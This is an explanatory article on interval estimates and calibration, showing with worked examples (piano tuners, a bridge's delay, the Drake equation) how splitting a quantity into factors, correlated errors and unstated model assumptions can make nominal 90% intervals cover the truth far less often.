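# When Step-by-Step Decomposition Makes Interval Estimates Worse

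## Interval estimates, calibration and breaking a quantity into factors

An interval estimate gives a low and a high value for an unknown quantity, and the probability that the quantity lies between them. For example, an engineer might say that a bridge will cost between $40 million and $90 million, with 90% probability. Many people arrive at such a range by splitting the quantity into factors, estimating each one and multiplying the results. Language models often do the same when they reason through a numerical question. This method uses what the estimator knows about each factor, but it can also produce a narrow range that misses the true value, for instance because the same mistake affects several factors or because the formula depends on an unstated assumption.

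Finding out whether splitting helps or hurts takes a way of checking intervals, and that is less simple than checking a single number.

### What a 90% interval means

An interval's nominal level is the probability stated for it. Someone who gives a 90% interval accepts a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it, so a single hit or miss doesn't show whether the interval was good. Intervals have to be checked over a set of questions. Their coverage is the share of them that contain the true value. Intervals are calibrated if their coverage equals their nominal level and overconfident if it is lower, which happens when they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

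Researchers use several names for these ranges. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked language models for "prediction intervals" on questions about future events. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for "credible intervals", and *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for "confidence intervals". Statisticians distinguish these terms, but all three papers test coverage in the same way, so "interval estimate" can refer to any of them.

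Checking calibration takes a fairly large set of questions. An estimator whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still get seven or fewer hits on ten questions about 7% of the time by chance. The standard deviation of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points on 100 questions and just under 1 point on 1,000, the size of Qin and Andriushchenko's set. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty questions that all depend on next year's oil price provide much less information than twenty independent ones.

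### Accuracy, width and coverage

An interval estimate usually comes with a central estimate, the value the estimator would give if allowed only one. The distance from the central estimate to the truth measures accuracy. The interval's width is the distance from its low end to its high end. Coverage depends on both accuracy and width, and it's easy to improve one of them while making coverage worse.

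Suppose an estimator answers ten questions, all in the same unit. The central estimates miss the truth by 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34 and 58, an average of 22. The estimator gives each question a 90% interval that extends 40 units on either side of the central estimate. Nine of the ten intervals contain the truth, which matches the 90% label.

Now the estimator spends a day on research, which halves every error. The estimator also feels much more confident and cuts the margin from 40 to 10. Five of the errors are now larger than the margin, so coverage drops to 50%.

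| | Average error | Margin on each side | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research | 22 | 40 | 80 | 90% |
| After research, margin cut to a quarter | 11 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| After research, margin cut to a half | 11 | 20 | 40 | 90% |

Coverage fell because the intervals shrank by more than the errors did. The research itself did no harm, since with a margin of 20 the estimator would have had better central estimates, narrower intervals and the same coverage as before. Both of the lower rows would count as clear successes in an experiment that measured only the error of the central estimates, so such an experiment can't show whether a method of estimating makes intervals better or worse.

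Coverage is also a flawed measure, because uninformative intervals can score well on it. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" achieves perfect coverage. An estimator can even hit exactly 90% by giving absurdly wide intervals on nine questions and a deliberately wrong one on the tenth. Wide intervals don't guarantee high coverage either. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, Anthropic's older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide 90% intervals, but only 68.0% of them contained the outcome.

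### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from *l* to *u* with nominal level 1 − α, it is

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. If the true value lies inside the interval, the distance is zero and the score is the interval's width. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 points to the score.

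Suppose an interval runs from 20 to 60 and the true value is 75. The interval is 40 wide and the true value lies 15 above its upper end, so its score is 40 + 20 × 15 = 340, where lower is better. An interval from 10 to 100 would score 90. If the true value were 50, the narrower interval would score better, with 40 against 90.

Because of the multiplier 2/α, estimators do best by reporting their intervals honestly. Suppose an estimator considers raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit. The extra width always adds one point to the penalty, but the change removes 20 points if the truth lies beyond the new upper end. Raising the end is therefore worthwhile if the estimator thinks the chance of that is more than 5%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best expected score comes from leaving 5% of the probability above the interval and 5% below, as a central 90% interval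 should. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

A score can improve while calibration gets worse. In the ten-question example, the intervals before the research have a width of 80 and a single miss, by 18. That miss adds 360 points, or 36 per question, for an average score of 80 + 36 = 116. The intervals with the margin of 10 have a width of 20 and five misses that total 35, for an average of 20 + 70 = 90. The score improved even though coverage fell from 90% to 50%, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty for excessive narrowness. The margin of 20 gives the best (lowest) score of the three, 58. A score alone doesn't show whether intervals achieved their stated coverage, so it helps when studies also report coverage and width.

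### Why multiplicative estimates need a logarithmic scale

Scoring errors in plain units causes trouble when the quantities differ greatly in size. In a set of questions that includes both the population of a country and the number of its airports, the population question would dominate the average score. Plain units also penalize overestimates more than underestimates that are wrong by the same factor. If the truth is 100, estimates of 25 and 400 are both wrong by a factor of four, but the first is off by 75 and the second by 300. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, describe both problems in forecasts of epidemics. Cases grow exponentially, so underestimating the growth rate brings a smaller penalty in plain units than overestimating it by the same amount.

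The remedy is to compare ratios. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. If the true value is 100, estimates of 25 and 400 both have an error ratio of 4. Logarithms turn ratios into differences. In base 10, both estimates are about 0.6 away from the true value. A difference of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

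Bosse and colleagues note that a proper score stays proper if one first takes logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, and Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the interval score this way. Epstein and colleagues ask for answers as exponents of ten, so the answers are already on a log scale. The reference answer to one of their questions, how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, is 13, meaning 10<sup>13</sup>. A 90% interval from 11 to 12 would have a width of 1 and miss by 1, so it would score 1 + 20 × 1 = 21.

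Changing the scale can't change coverage, because a value that lies between an interval's endpoints still does when all three are converted to logarithms. It does change the widths and scores of intervals, and sometimes which forecasts score better. When Bosse and colleagues rescored a European collection of COVID-19 predictions on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the forecasting models changed. The right ranking depends on the purpose. A health ministry may well care most about errors where case numbers are largest, and scoring the original case counts gives those errors more weight.

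Another reason to work with logarithms for quantities that come from multiplication is that a bell curve can imply impossible values. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, give the example of insulin concentrations in rat blood, which a published article summarised as 296 ± 172. If the concentrations followed a bell curve, the 95% range would be −48 to 640, and about 4% of the rats would have negative concentrations. Limpert and Stahel explain that many small effects tend to produce a bell curve when they add up, but a log-normal distribution when they multiply. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms follow a bell curve and the values themselves have a long tail to the right. Using this distribution, they recalculate the 95% range for the rats as 87 to 753.

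They write such ranges with a "times-divide" sign, and a version of it is useful here. An interval of ×/÷ *k* runs from the central estimate divided by *k* to the central estimate multiplied by *k*. For example, 20 ×/÷ 2 means 10 to 40, and 2,000 ×/÷ 2 means 1,000 to 4,000. The second interval is a hundred times as wide in plain units, but the two have the same width on a logarithmic scale. For a range given as two numbers, the centre is the square root of their product and *k* is the square root of their ratio, so 10 to 200 becomes roughly 45 ×/÷ 4.5.

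Readers need to know which probability goes with *k*. In Limpert and Stahel's notation, the number after the sign gives a range containing about two thirds of the values, and squaring it gives a 95% range. Engineers who assess the risk of rare failures use a convention closer to the one needed here. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA guide by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, defines an "error factor" as the 95th percentile divided by the median. For a log-normal quantity, this is the *k* of a 90% interval. If a component's failure rate has a median of 50 per million hours and an error factor of 3, its 90% interval is about 17 to 150 per million hours.

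The central estimate in this notation is the median, which the true value is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The average is higher because the distribution has a long right-hand tail. With the same median of 50 and an error factor of 9, Britton and colleagues get an average failure rate of 122.

Logarithms are convenient for multiplying factors because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, showed that if the factors are log-normal, risk analysts can work out the uncertainty of their product with a desk calculator, where they had usually run simulations with random numbers. However, the ×/÷ notation makes no sense for quantities that can be zero or negative, and it works badly for large percentages, because 80% ×/÷ 2 would run up to 160%.

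### Fermi estimation and the piano tuners

The physicist Enrico Fermi used to ask students in his introductory course to estimate how many piano tuners there were in Chicago without looking anything up. Conrad (2017), in *Physics Puzzler*, describes the aim as an answer within an order of magnitude of the right one. Fermi estimation replaces a quantity that is hard to guess with several that are easier to guess. In AAMT's *Piano tuners*, a page for mathematics teachers, Fermi starts from a population of 3 million. With four people to a family, there are 750,000 families, and if one family in five owns a piano, there are 150,000 pianos. He then asks how many pianos one tuner can look after. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008) calls the same technique divide-and-conquer reasoning and uses the piano tuners as an example of a problem that breaks up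 into unlike parts.

The classic version has no intervals. To see what happens to uncertainty, take an invented city and give each factor a 90% interval:

| Factor | Central estimate | 90% interval | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1.2 million | ×/÷ 1.1 | 1.09 million | 1.32 million |
| Share of households with a piano | 5% | ×/÷ 2 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Tunings per piano per year | 0.5 | ×/÷ 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
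| Tunings per tuner per year | 800 | ×/÷ 1.5 | 533 | 1,200 |

The intervals differ in width because some factors are better known than others. A census gives the number of households to within a few per cent, but few people know even roughly how often the average piano is tuned.

For the central estimate, 5 per cent of 1.2 million households gives 60,000 pianos. At one tuning every two years, they need 30,000 tunings a year. One tuner does 800 a year, so the city has work for 30,000 / 800 = 37.5 tuners. On the logarithmic scale, the same calculation uses only addition and subtraction: 6.08 − 1.30 − 0.30 − 2.90 is about 1.57, and 10 to that power is 37.5, apart from rounding.

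That number is a decomposed estimate, computed from separate estimates of the factors. A person who knows the city could instead make a direct estimate, such as "somewhere between 10 and 200 tuners". The central values of the two estimates, 37.5 and about 45, hardly differ, but the ranges may differ a great deal, depending on how the four intervals in the table combine. Both methods rely on people's intervals, which are usually too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, which would make a nominal 90% interval roughly a 50% one. Under what conditions does splitting the problem bring the coverage of the final intervals closer to their nominal level or push it further away?

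## How uncertainty in the factors combines into uncertainty in the result

The range for the estimated number of piano tuners depends on both the four factor intervals and how the errors in the factors are related. Unrelated errors usually cancel in part, but errors that all push the answer the same way don't cancel, so the same four intervals lead to a much wider range.

### The rule for products

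Take two factors, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors in their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the error in the result is *e*₁ + *e*₂. Its square is

(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*e*₁*e*₂

If the errors average zero, the average of a squared error is its variance. Averaging both sides therefore shows that the variance of the result is the variance of the first factor, plus the variance of the second, plus twice the average of *e*₁*e*₂. The average of *e*₁*e*₂ is the covariance. It is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs and zero if they are unrelated. It equals ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors and ρ is their correlation, a number from −1 to 1.

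With more factors, every factor contributes a variance and every pair contributes twice its covariance:

variance of the log of the product = Σ σ<sub>i</sub>² + 2 Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> ρ<sub>ij</sub>σ<sub>i</sub>σ<sub>j</sub>

Covariances matter more as the formula gets longer, because four factors have six pairs and ten have 45. Dividing by a factor reverses the sign of its error. A factor that appears more than once is perfectly correlated with itself. If a spherical tank's radius is uncertain by ×/÷ 1.5, its volume is uncertain by 1.5 cubed, or ×/÷ 3.4.

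If the log errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval of ×/÷ *k* extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so log *k* is 1.645σ. Since the multiplier is the same for every factor, the rule works directly on the values of log *k*, with no need to calculate standard deviations. For the piano tuners:

| Factor | *k* | log₁₀ *k* | Squared | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 1.1 | 0.041 | 0.0017 | 1% |
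| Share of households with a piano | 2 | 0.301 | 0.0906 | 42% |
| Tunings per piano per year | 2 | 0.301 | 0.0906 | 42% |
| Tunings per tuner per year | 1.5 | 0.176 | 0.0310 | 14% |

If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero. The squares add up to 0.214, whose square root is 0.463, and 10 to the power 0.463 is 2.9. The decomposed estimate is 37.5 ×/÷ 2.9, or about 13 to 109 tuners.

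If the errors are fully aligned, every correlation is 1 and the values of log *k* add. The combined multiplier is then 1.1 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6.6, and the range is about 6 to 247. An estimator gets the same range by combining all the least favourable ends of the factor intervals, and then all the most favourable ones.

Errors are "aligned" here when they push the answer in the same direction. The number of tunings per tuner is a divisor, so overestimating it lowers the answer. If someone overestimates all four factors to a matching degree, the errors partly cancel, and the range is 1.1 × 2 × 2 / 1.5, or ×/÷ 2.9, almost exactly what it would be if the errors were independent. The errors compound when an estimator thinks that pianos are more common than they are, that owners tune them more often and that tuners work more slowly, because all three mistakes raise the answer.

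The direct estimate of 10 to 200 tuners was 45 ×/÷ 4.5. The decomposed range is narrower than the direct one if the errors are independent and wider if they are fully aligned. If the errors' effects on the answer all have the same pairwise correlation, the two ranges are equally wide when that correlation is about 0.46.

Because the log widths are squared before they are added, the factors with the widest ranges account for most of the uncertainty in the result. Knowing the number of households exactly would barely narrow the result's range. Narrowing the share of households with a piano from ×/÷ 2 to ×/÷ 1.2, perhaps with a small survey, would reduce the range calculated for independent factors from ×/÷ 2.9 to ×/÷ 2.3.

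### The number of steps

Splitting a quantity into more parts has opposite effects on the relative margins of sums and products. Suppose a budget has 16 items of $100, each with a 90% margin of ±40%, or $40. If the errors are independent, the margin on the $1,600 total is √16 × $40 = $160, or only ±10%. The percentage is smaller because the dollar margin grows with the square root of the number of items, while the total grows in proportion to the number of items.

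A product has no such averaging. The log widths still combine as a square root, but the thing that matters is their total, and each uncertain factor adds to it. If *n* independent factors each have an interval of ×/÷ *k*, the product has an interval of ×/÷ *k*<sup>√*n*</sup>. For factors of ×/÷ 2:

| Number of factors | Independent errors | Fully aligned errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×/÷ 2 | ×/÷ 2 |
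| 4 | ×/÷ 4 | ×/÷ 16 |
| 9 | ×/÷ 8 | ×/÷ 512 |
| 16 | ×/÷ 16 | ×/÷ 65,536 |

A longer formula can still do better, because splitting a factor also removes that factor's own uncertainty. But the new parts must be enough easier to estimate than the original to make up for there being more of them. To match a direct estimate that is uncertain by ×/÷ 4.5, four equally uncertain factors with independent errors can each be uncertain by up to ×/÷ 2.1. If their errors are fully aligned, the limit is ×/÷ 1.45.

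*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide for forecasters, advises splitting a quantity only if one can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the whole. The calculation supports only the accuracy condition. An estimator who feels more confident about the parts without knowing them any better will get a narrower interval around an estimate that is no closer to the truth.

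### When every factor interval is too narrow

If ten factors are independent and each one's interval is too narrow, the overconfidence does not accumulate in their product, at least in terms of coverage.

Suppose a product has any number of factors, and each factor's stated log width is the same fraction *c* of the width it should have. Every squared term in the sum is then *c*² times its correct value, and so is the total, which makes the square root *c* times its correct value. The interval for the product is therefore too narrow by the same fraction as the intervals for the factors. If the log errors are bell-shaped, it also has the same coverage as those intervals.

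The nominal 90% intervals of the experts in the NASA guide are really closer to 50% intervals, which would make them about 41% as wide as they should be. The interval for the product of their factors would also contain the truth about half the time, so multiplication alone doesn't make calibration worse.

It does make the misses larger. If those experts had supplied the piano-tuner intervals, the product's interval should have been ×/÷ 13 instead of ×/÷ 2.9, and a well-calibrated 90% range would have run from about 3 tuners to 500.

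Factor intervals are unlikely to be equally overconfident. Suppose the estimator misjudges only the share of households with a piano, giving a 90% interval of ×/÷ 2 when it should be ×/÷ 5. That interval's coverage is about 52%, but the final interval's is still about 67%, because the uncertainty in the other three factors was judged correctly and also widens the final interval. A similar mistake about the number of households would hardly change the final coverage. So the coverage of a product depends mostly on whether the estimator judged the most uncertain factors well.

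### What correlated errors do to coverage

The reassuring result about coverage fails when the errors are correlated and the estimator combines the intervals as if they weren't. For *n* equally uncertain factors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the result is

*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² = *n*σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The independent calculation gives only *n*σ². The true spread on the log scale is therefore larger by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With five factors and a correlation of 0.3 that is 1.48, and with ten factors it is 1.92. Even if every factor interval is perfectly calibrated, the coverage of a nominal 90% interval for the product falls as follows:

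| Correlation between each pair | 2 factors | 5 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 66% | 52% |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in a set of estimates, but with ten factors it raises the share of misses from 10% to 23%. This is the simplest mathematical reason that splitting a problem can make the final interval too narrow, even when every factor estimate is honest and the arithmetic is correct.

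When factors are positively correlated, each factor's error can be treated as the sum of a common part, which is the same for all of them, and a separate part. A correlation of 0.3 then means that the common part accounts for 30% of each factor's variance. The separate parts partly cancel across factors, while the common part adds up in full. The common part might come from a source the estimator used for several factors, or from the estimator's own experience. For example, someone who grew up among musicians may overestimate both how many households own a piano and how often they have it tuned.

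The correlation that matters is between the errors in the estimates, not between the quantities themselves. Cities with more pianos per household may well have them tuned more often, but this matters only if learning that the piano share is higher than expected would give the estimator reason to raise their estimate of how often pianos are tuned.

A constant bias is the extreme case, since it is the same error in every factor and on every question. Suppose an estimator's factors are typically 20% too high, and each has a 90% interval of ×/÷ 1.5, which is wide enough for the random errors but doesn't allow for the bias. The interval for a single factor then contains the true value about 81% of the time. This falls to about 56% for the product of four factors and about 24% for the product of ten. With ten factors, the bias compounds to 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or 6.2, while a calculation that treats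 the errors as independent widens the interval only to ×/÷ 3.6.

Correlation can also reduce the uncertainty in the result. If two factors, each uncertain by ×/÷ 2, have errors with a correlation of −0.5, their product is also uncertain by ×/÷ 2. Treating the errors as independent would give ×/÷ 2.7, which is too wide. Such a correlation could arise if the estimator knows the total number of pianos fairly well from sales records, because an overestimate of the number of households would then go with an underestimate of the share that own a piano.

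Shared errors also widen the margin of a sum. If the item errors have a correlation of 0.3, the budget of 16 items has a margin of ±23% instead of ±10%, and splitting it into smaller items would not bring the margin below ±22%. But *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* identifies multiplicative estimates as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

### When splitting reduces random error

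The comparison so far has taken the errors in the factors as given. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) asked when splitting a judgement produces less random error than making it directly. They used a model from psychological testing that treats an answer as a stable "true score" plus a random error that varies from one occasion to the next. The standard deviation of that error is called the standard error of measurement.

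Their case is the probability of an event *A*, which an estimator works out from a set of background events *B*₁ to *B*<sub>n</sub>, exactly one of which will happen:

P(*A*) = Σ P(*A* | *B*<sub>i</sub>) × P(*B*<sub>i</sub>)

An engineer might estimate the chance that a bridge will be late by considering a hard winter and a mild one separately. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, a dissertation in systems engineering, sets out the model. The estimator's probability for each background event is a true score β<sub>i</sub> plus an error δ<sub>i</sub>. The conditional probability of *A* is a true score π<sub>i</sub> plus an error ε<sub>i</sub>. Errors of the same type may be correlated with one another, but the model takes the δ errors to be unrelated to the ε errors. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging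 the squared error gives the variance of the combined estimate:

Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> [π<sub>i</sub>π<sub>j</sub> cov(δ<sub>i</sub>, δ<sub>j</sub>) + β<sub>i</sub>β<sub>j</sub> cov(ε<sub>i</sub>, ε<sub>j</sub>) + cov(δ<sub>i</sub>, δ<sub>j</sub>) cov(ε<sub>i</sub>, ε<sub>j</sub>)]

Suppose the engineer's true scores are a 30% chance of a hard winter, an 80% chance of delay in a hard winter and a 40% chance in a mild one. The combined probability is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%. Let every judgement, including a direct estimate of the 52%, have a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the errors in the two conditional probabilities are independent, they contribute (0.3² + 0.7²) × 100 = 58 to the variance. The error in the chance of a hard winter contributes (0.8 − 0.4)² × 100 = 16, because a one-point error in that chance changes the answer by 0.4 points. The final term, where errors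 multiply, adds 2. The total is 76, which gives the combined estimate a standard error of 8.7 points.

Splitting has therefore reduced the random error, even though none of the component judgements was any more precise than the direct one. The improvement shrinks if the two conditional errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the conditional errors | Standard error of the combined estimate |
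|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.4 points |
| 0.6 | 10.0 points |
| 1 | 10.8 points |

At a correlation of 0.6 the engineer gains nothing from splitting, and above that a direct estimate is better. Cho reports that Ravinder and colleagues concluded that splitting can reduce error considerably, particularly when people can judge the components more precisely than the target.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to Fermi estimates. First, its formula is a weighted average. Errors in an average partly cancel, as they do in the budget, so equally precise components are enough for an improvement. Multiplying factors doesn't give this benefit. Second, the model defines "true score" as the answer a person would give on average over many occasions, whether or not it is correct. If an engineer always underestimates the effect of hard winters, the model doesn't count that as error.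 The engineer's estimates can therefore become more consistent and still be wrong, and the interval can be too narrow if the engineer takes consistency for accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy can improve as well. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students assessed 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and through a related event, then repeated the questionnaire to measure reliability. The indirect assessments were more reliable and also more accurate on a quadratic scoring rule. However, they combined probabilities as weighted averages, so the result may not apply to products.

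### How finely to split

Ravinder and colleagues also found that adding components reduces error only up to a point, which later researchers tried to locate. *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility* (Ravinder and Kleinmuntz, 1991) extended the analysis of random error to choices in which people rate each option on several attributes and add up the ratings. Cho worked out that in most cases the variance of the total falls as attributes are added, but by less with each one.

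Cho then ran an experiment in which people rated six hypothetical jobs twice, two weeks apart. They used four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes. The average difference between a person's two ratings shrank as the detail increased, again with diminishing returns. However, the correlation between the two sessions didn't change significantly, so finer splitting made the scores steadier without clearly making the order of preference steadier.

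Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, gave examples in which a poor choice of how far to split a quantity into factors, or how to recombine them, led to significant inaccuracies. Until then, people had treated the extent of splitting as largely a matter of judgement.

The early models held the quality of the components fixed as their number grew. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) argues that this is unreasonable and, for some of the quantities involved, mathematically impossible. For example, an engineer who can judge the chance of a hard winter to within 10 points won't be equally well informed about each of fifty kinds of winter. Depending on how quality changes with the number of components, splitting may never be worthwhile, may always be worthwhile, or may help only near an optimal number of events.

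The choice of events matters as much as their number. Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, compared splits that are more and less informative about the target. When people know the probabilities of the background events reasonably well, the results resemble those for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups of similar people. For the bridge, splitting by the weather is more useful than splitting by who wins the next mayoral election, because knowing the weather helps the engineer more in predicting delays.

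The bridge calculation also shows why the probabilities of the events need to be fairly precise. A more informative split has a larger gap between the conditional probabilities, and that gap multiplies any error in the estimated chance of a hard winter. If the gap were 80 points instead of 40, the same 10-point error would contribute 64 to the variance instead of 16.

### The Drake equation

All of this assumes that the estimator gives each factor a range and carries it through the calculation. Many Fermi estimates use single values instead, which can matter a great deal when estimating the number of extraterrestrial civilizations. In 1950 Fermi asked his colleagues why there was no sign of them: "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one would produce a great many civilizations, yet nobody has seen any. The number of detectable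 civilizations in the galaxy is usually estimated with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the conflict comes from multiplying single values. In their first, artificial example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its middle value, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so 100 inhabited stars are expected and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But when they drew each factor at random from its range and repeated this many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases.

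The middle values are correct for the individual factors, but several factors can be low at once, which makes their product very low. In this example, the median number of inhabited stars is about 9, while the average is 100 because a minority of draws have very high values.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used the following ranges to represent current knowledge. They spread probability evenly across each range on a logarithmic scale, except for the origin of life.

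| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | Calculated from a rate that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude |
| Fraction of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those with detectable civilizations | 0.01 to 1 |
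| Years for which a civilization is detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Multiplying the averages of these seven distributions gives about 27 million civilizations, and multiplying their medians gives about 2,000. With either number, it would seem very strange that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. The full distribution has the same average, but its median is 0.32, with a 52% probability of fewer than one civilization per galaxy. The paper concludes that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone. It also rejects the common defence that the equation only aims at an order of magnitude, because the uncertainty in the factors makes the answer span more than a handful of orders of magnitude.

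Almost all of the extra width comes from the origin of life. The paper gives the rate at which life begins a log-normal distribution with a median of one event per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About half of that distribution implies that life begins on most habitable planets, and the rest extends down to fractions so small that life would be unique in the observable universe. By the rule for products, this factor supplies over 99% of the variance of the log result. It also makes the result lopsided, with two humps, so although the variances still add, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.645 would not give a correct 90% interval.

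The 52% therefore depends heavily on one judgement about one factor. Sandberg and colleagues defend it by noting that raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude has little effect. They also still get a 41% probability of fewer than one civilization when they fix every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature. Neither check changes the enormous width of the rate's distribution.

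Another of their calculations avoids that judgement by repeatedly drawing one published estimate at random for each factor and multiplying the draws. The median product was 100 civilizations, but 30% of the products were below one. The published totals ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, or 11 orders of magnitude, whereas the lower tail of the products spanned more than 30.

Both calculations treat the factors as independent. The authors tested two physical reasons for a correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets together, and found modest effects. Published estimates can also be correlated, because an astronomer who is optimistic about one factor may be optimistic about the others. Drawing the factors separately removes that link, which makes extreme products too rare. It also creates a bias in the other direction. Much of the disagreement about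 habitable planets, the paper notes, concerns which requirements belong to that factor and which to the origin of life. Someone who counts a requirement under one factor leaves it out of the other, so low values in one should go with higher values in the other. Random recombination can pair two low values that both include the same obstacle, and so count it twice.

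## What happens when the estimate depends on an unstated assumption

The piano-tuner and Drake equation calculations vary the factors but keep each formula fixed. Each formula rests on structural assumptions about what the factors are and how they combine. The piano-tuner formula assumes that every piano belongs to a household and that every tuner works full time. Neither assumption appears in the table of factors, so neither has an interval, and doubts about them don't widen the final range.

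### Uncertainty about the formula

Suppose a second estimator uses a different formula for the same city and includes 10,000 pianos in schools, churches and concert halls, each tuned twice a year. That raises the total from 30,000 tunings a year to 50,000. The second estimator also counts part-time tuners, which lowers the average from 800 tunings per tuner to 500. The estimate is now 100 tuners instead of 37.5.

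If the factors in both formulas are equally uncertain, each formula gives an interval of ×/÷ 2.9. Someone who thinks that either formula could be right can combine them with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within each formula + variance between the formulas' central estimates

On the logarithmic scale, the variance within each formula is (0.463 / 1.645)², or 0.079. The two central estimates are 0.426 apart. With equal weights, each is 0.213 from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.213², or 0.045. The total variance of 0.125 gives a 90% interval of about 16 to 233 tuners, which is 61 divided and multiplied by 3.8. If the formulas get equal weight, the first estimator's range of 13 to 109 has only a 73% chance of containing the true number.

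A calculation inside one formula gives only the first term. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a common practice in which analysts search for a single best structure, then proceed as if they knew it to be correct. This sets the second term to zero, "often inappropriately".

Draper's example is a set of oil-price forecasts from 1980, when a group at Stanford ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios. The models' forecasts for 1986 under the main scenario imply a 90% range of about $27 to $51 a barrel. When Draper gave weight to all twelve scenarios and allowed for prediction error within each model, the range widened to about $20 to $92, and differences between scenarios and between models made up 80% of the variance. The actual price was about $13, below even the wider range.

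An analyst can apply the law of total variance only to formulas that someone has written down. Draper notes that a structure with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the data show. An analyst can't include every possible structure, because there are too many. Even for ten yes-or-no observations, describing all the possible models takes more than 1,000 numbers. Draper considers choosing which structures to include the step that leaves the most room for regret.

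### An omitted factor in the piano-tuner estimate

An estimator who can't list the alternatives can still estimate how far off the formula might be as a whole. With the original four factors, the estimator could treat the correct answer as the formula's answer times an unlisted factor with a central value of 1 and a 90% interval of ×/÷ 3. Pianos in schools and churches push this factor above 1, and so do part-time tuners. Tuners from neighbouring towns push it below 1, because they do some of the city's work but aren't among its tuners.

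If the unlisted factor is independent of the others, the rule for products still applies. The squared log widths of the four listed factors add up to 0.214. The unlisted factor adds 0.228, more than the other four combined. The square root of the total is 0.664, so the correct 90% interval is ×/÷ 4.6, or about 8 to 173 tuners. The stated interval of ×/÷ 2.9 contains the true value about 75% of the time.

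Now the estimator uses a household survey and tuners' records to narrow both of the ×/÷ 2 factors, the share of households with a piano and the number of tunings per piano, to ×/÷ 1.2 each. For simplicity, suppose the central estimate stays at 37.5.

| | Stated 90% interval | Correct 90% interval | Coverage of the stated interval | Median error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before research | ×/÷ 2.9 | ×/÷ 4.6 | 75% | 1.87 |
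| After research | ×/÷ 1.6 | ×/÷ 3.3 | 50% | 1.64 |
| All four factors known exactly | No width | ×/÷ 3 | 0% | 1.57 |

The research made the estimate more accurate but reduced the nominal 90% interval's coverage to 50%, even though the estimator made no mistake with any listed factor.

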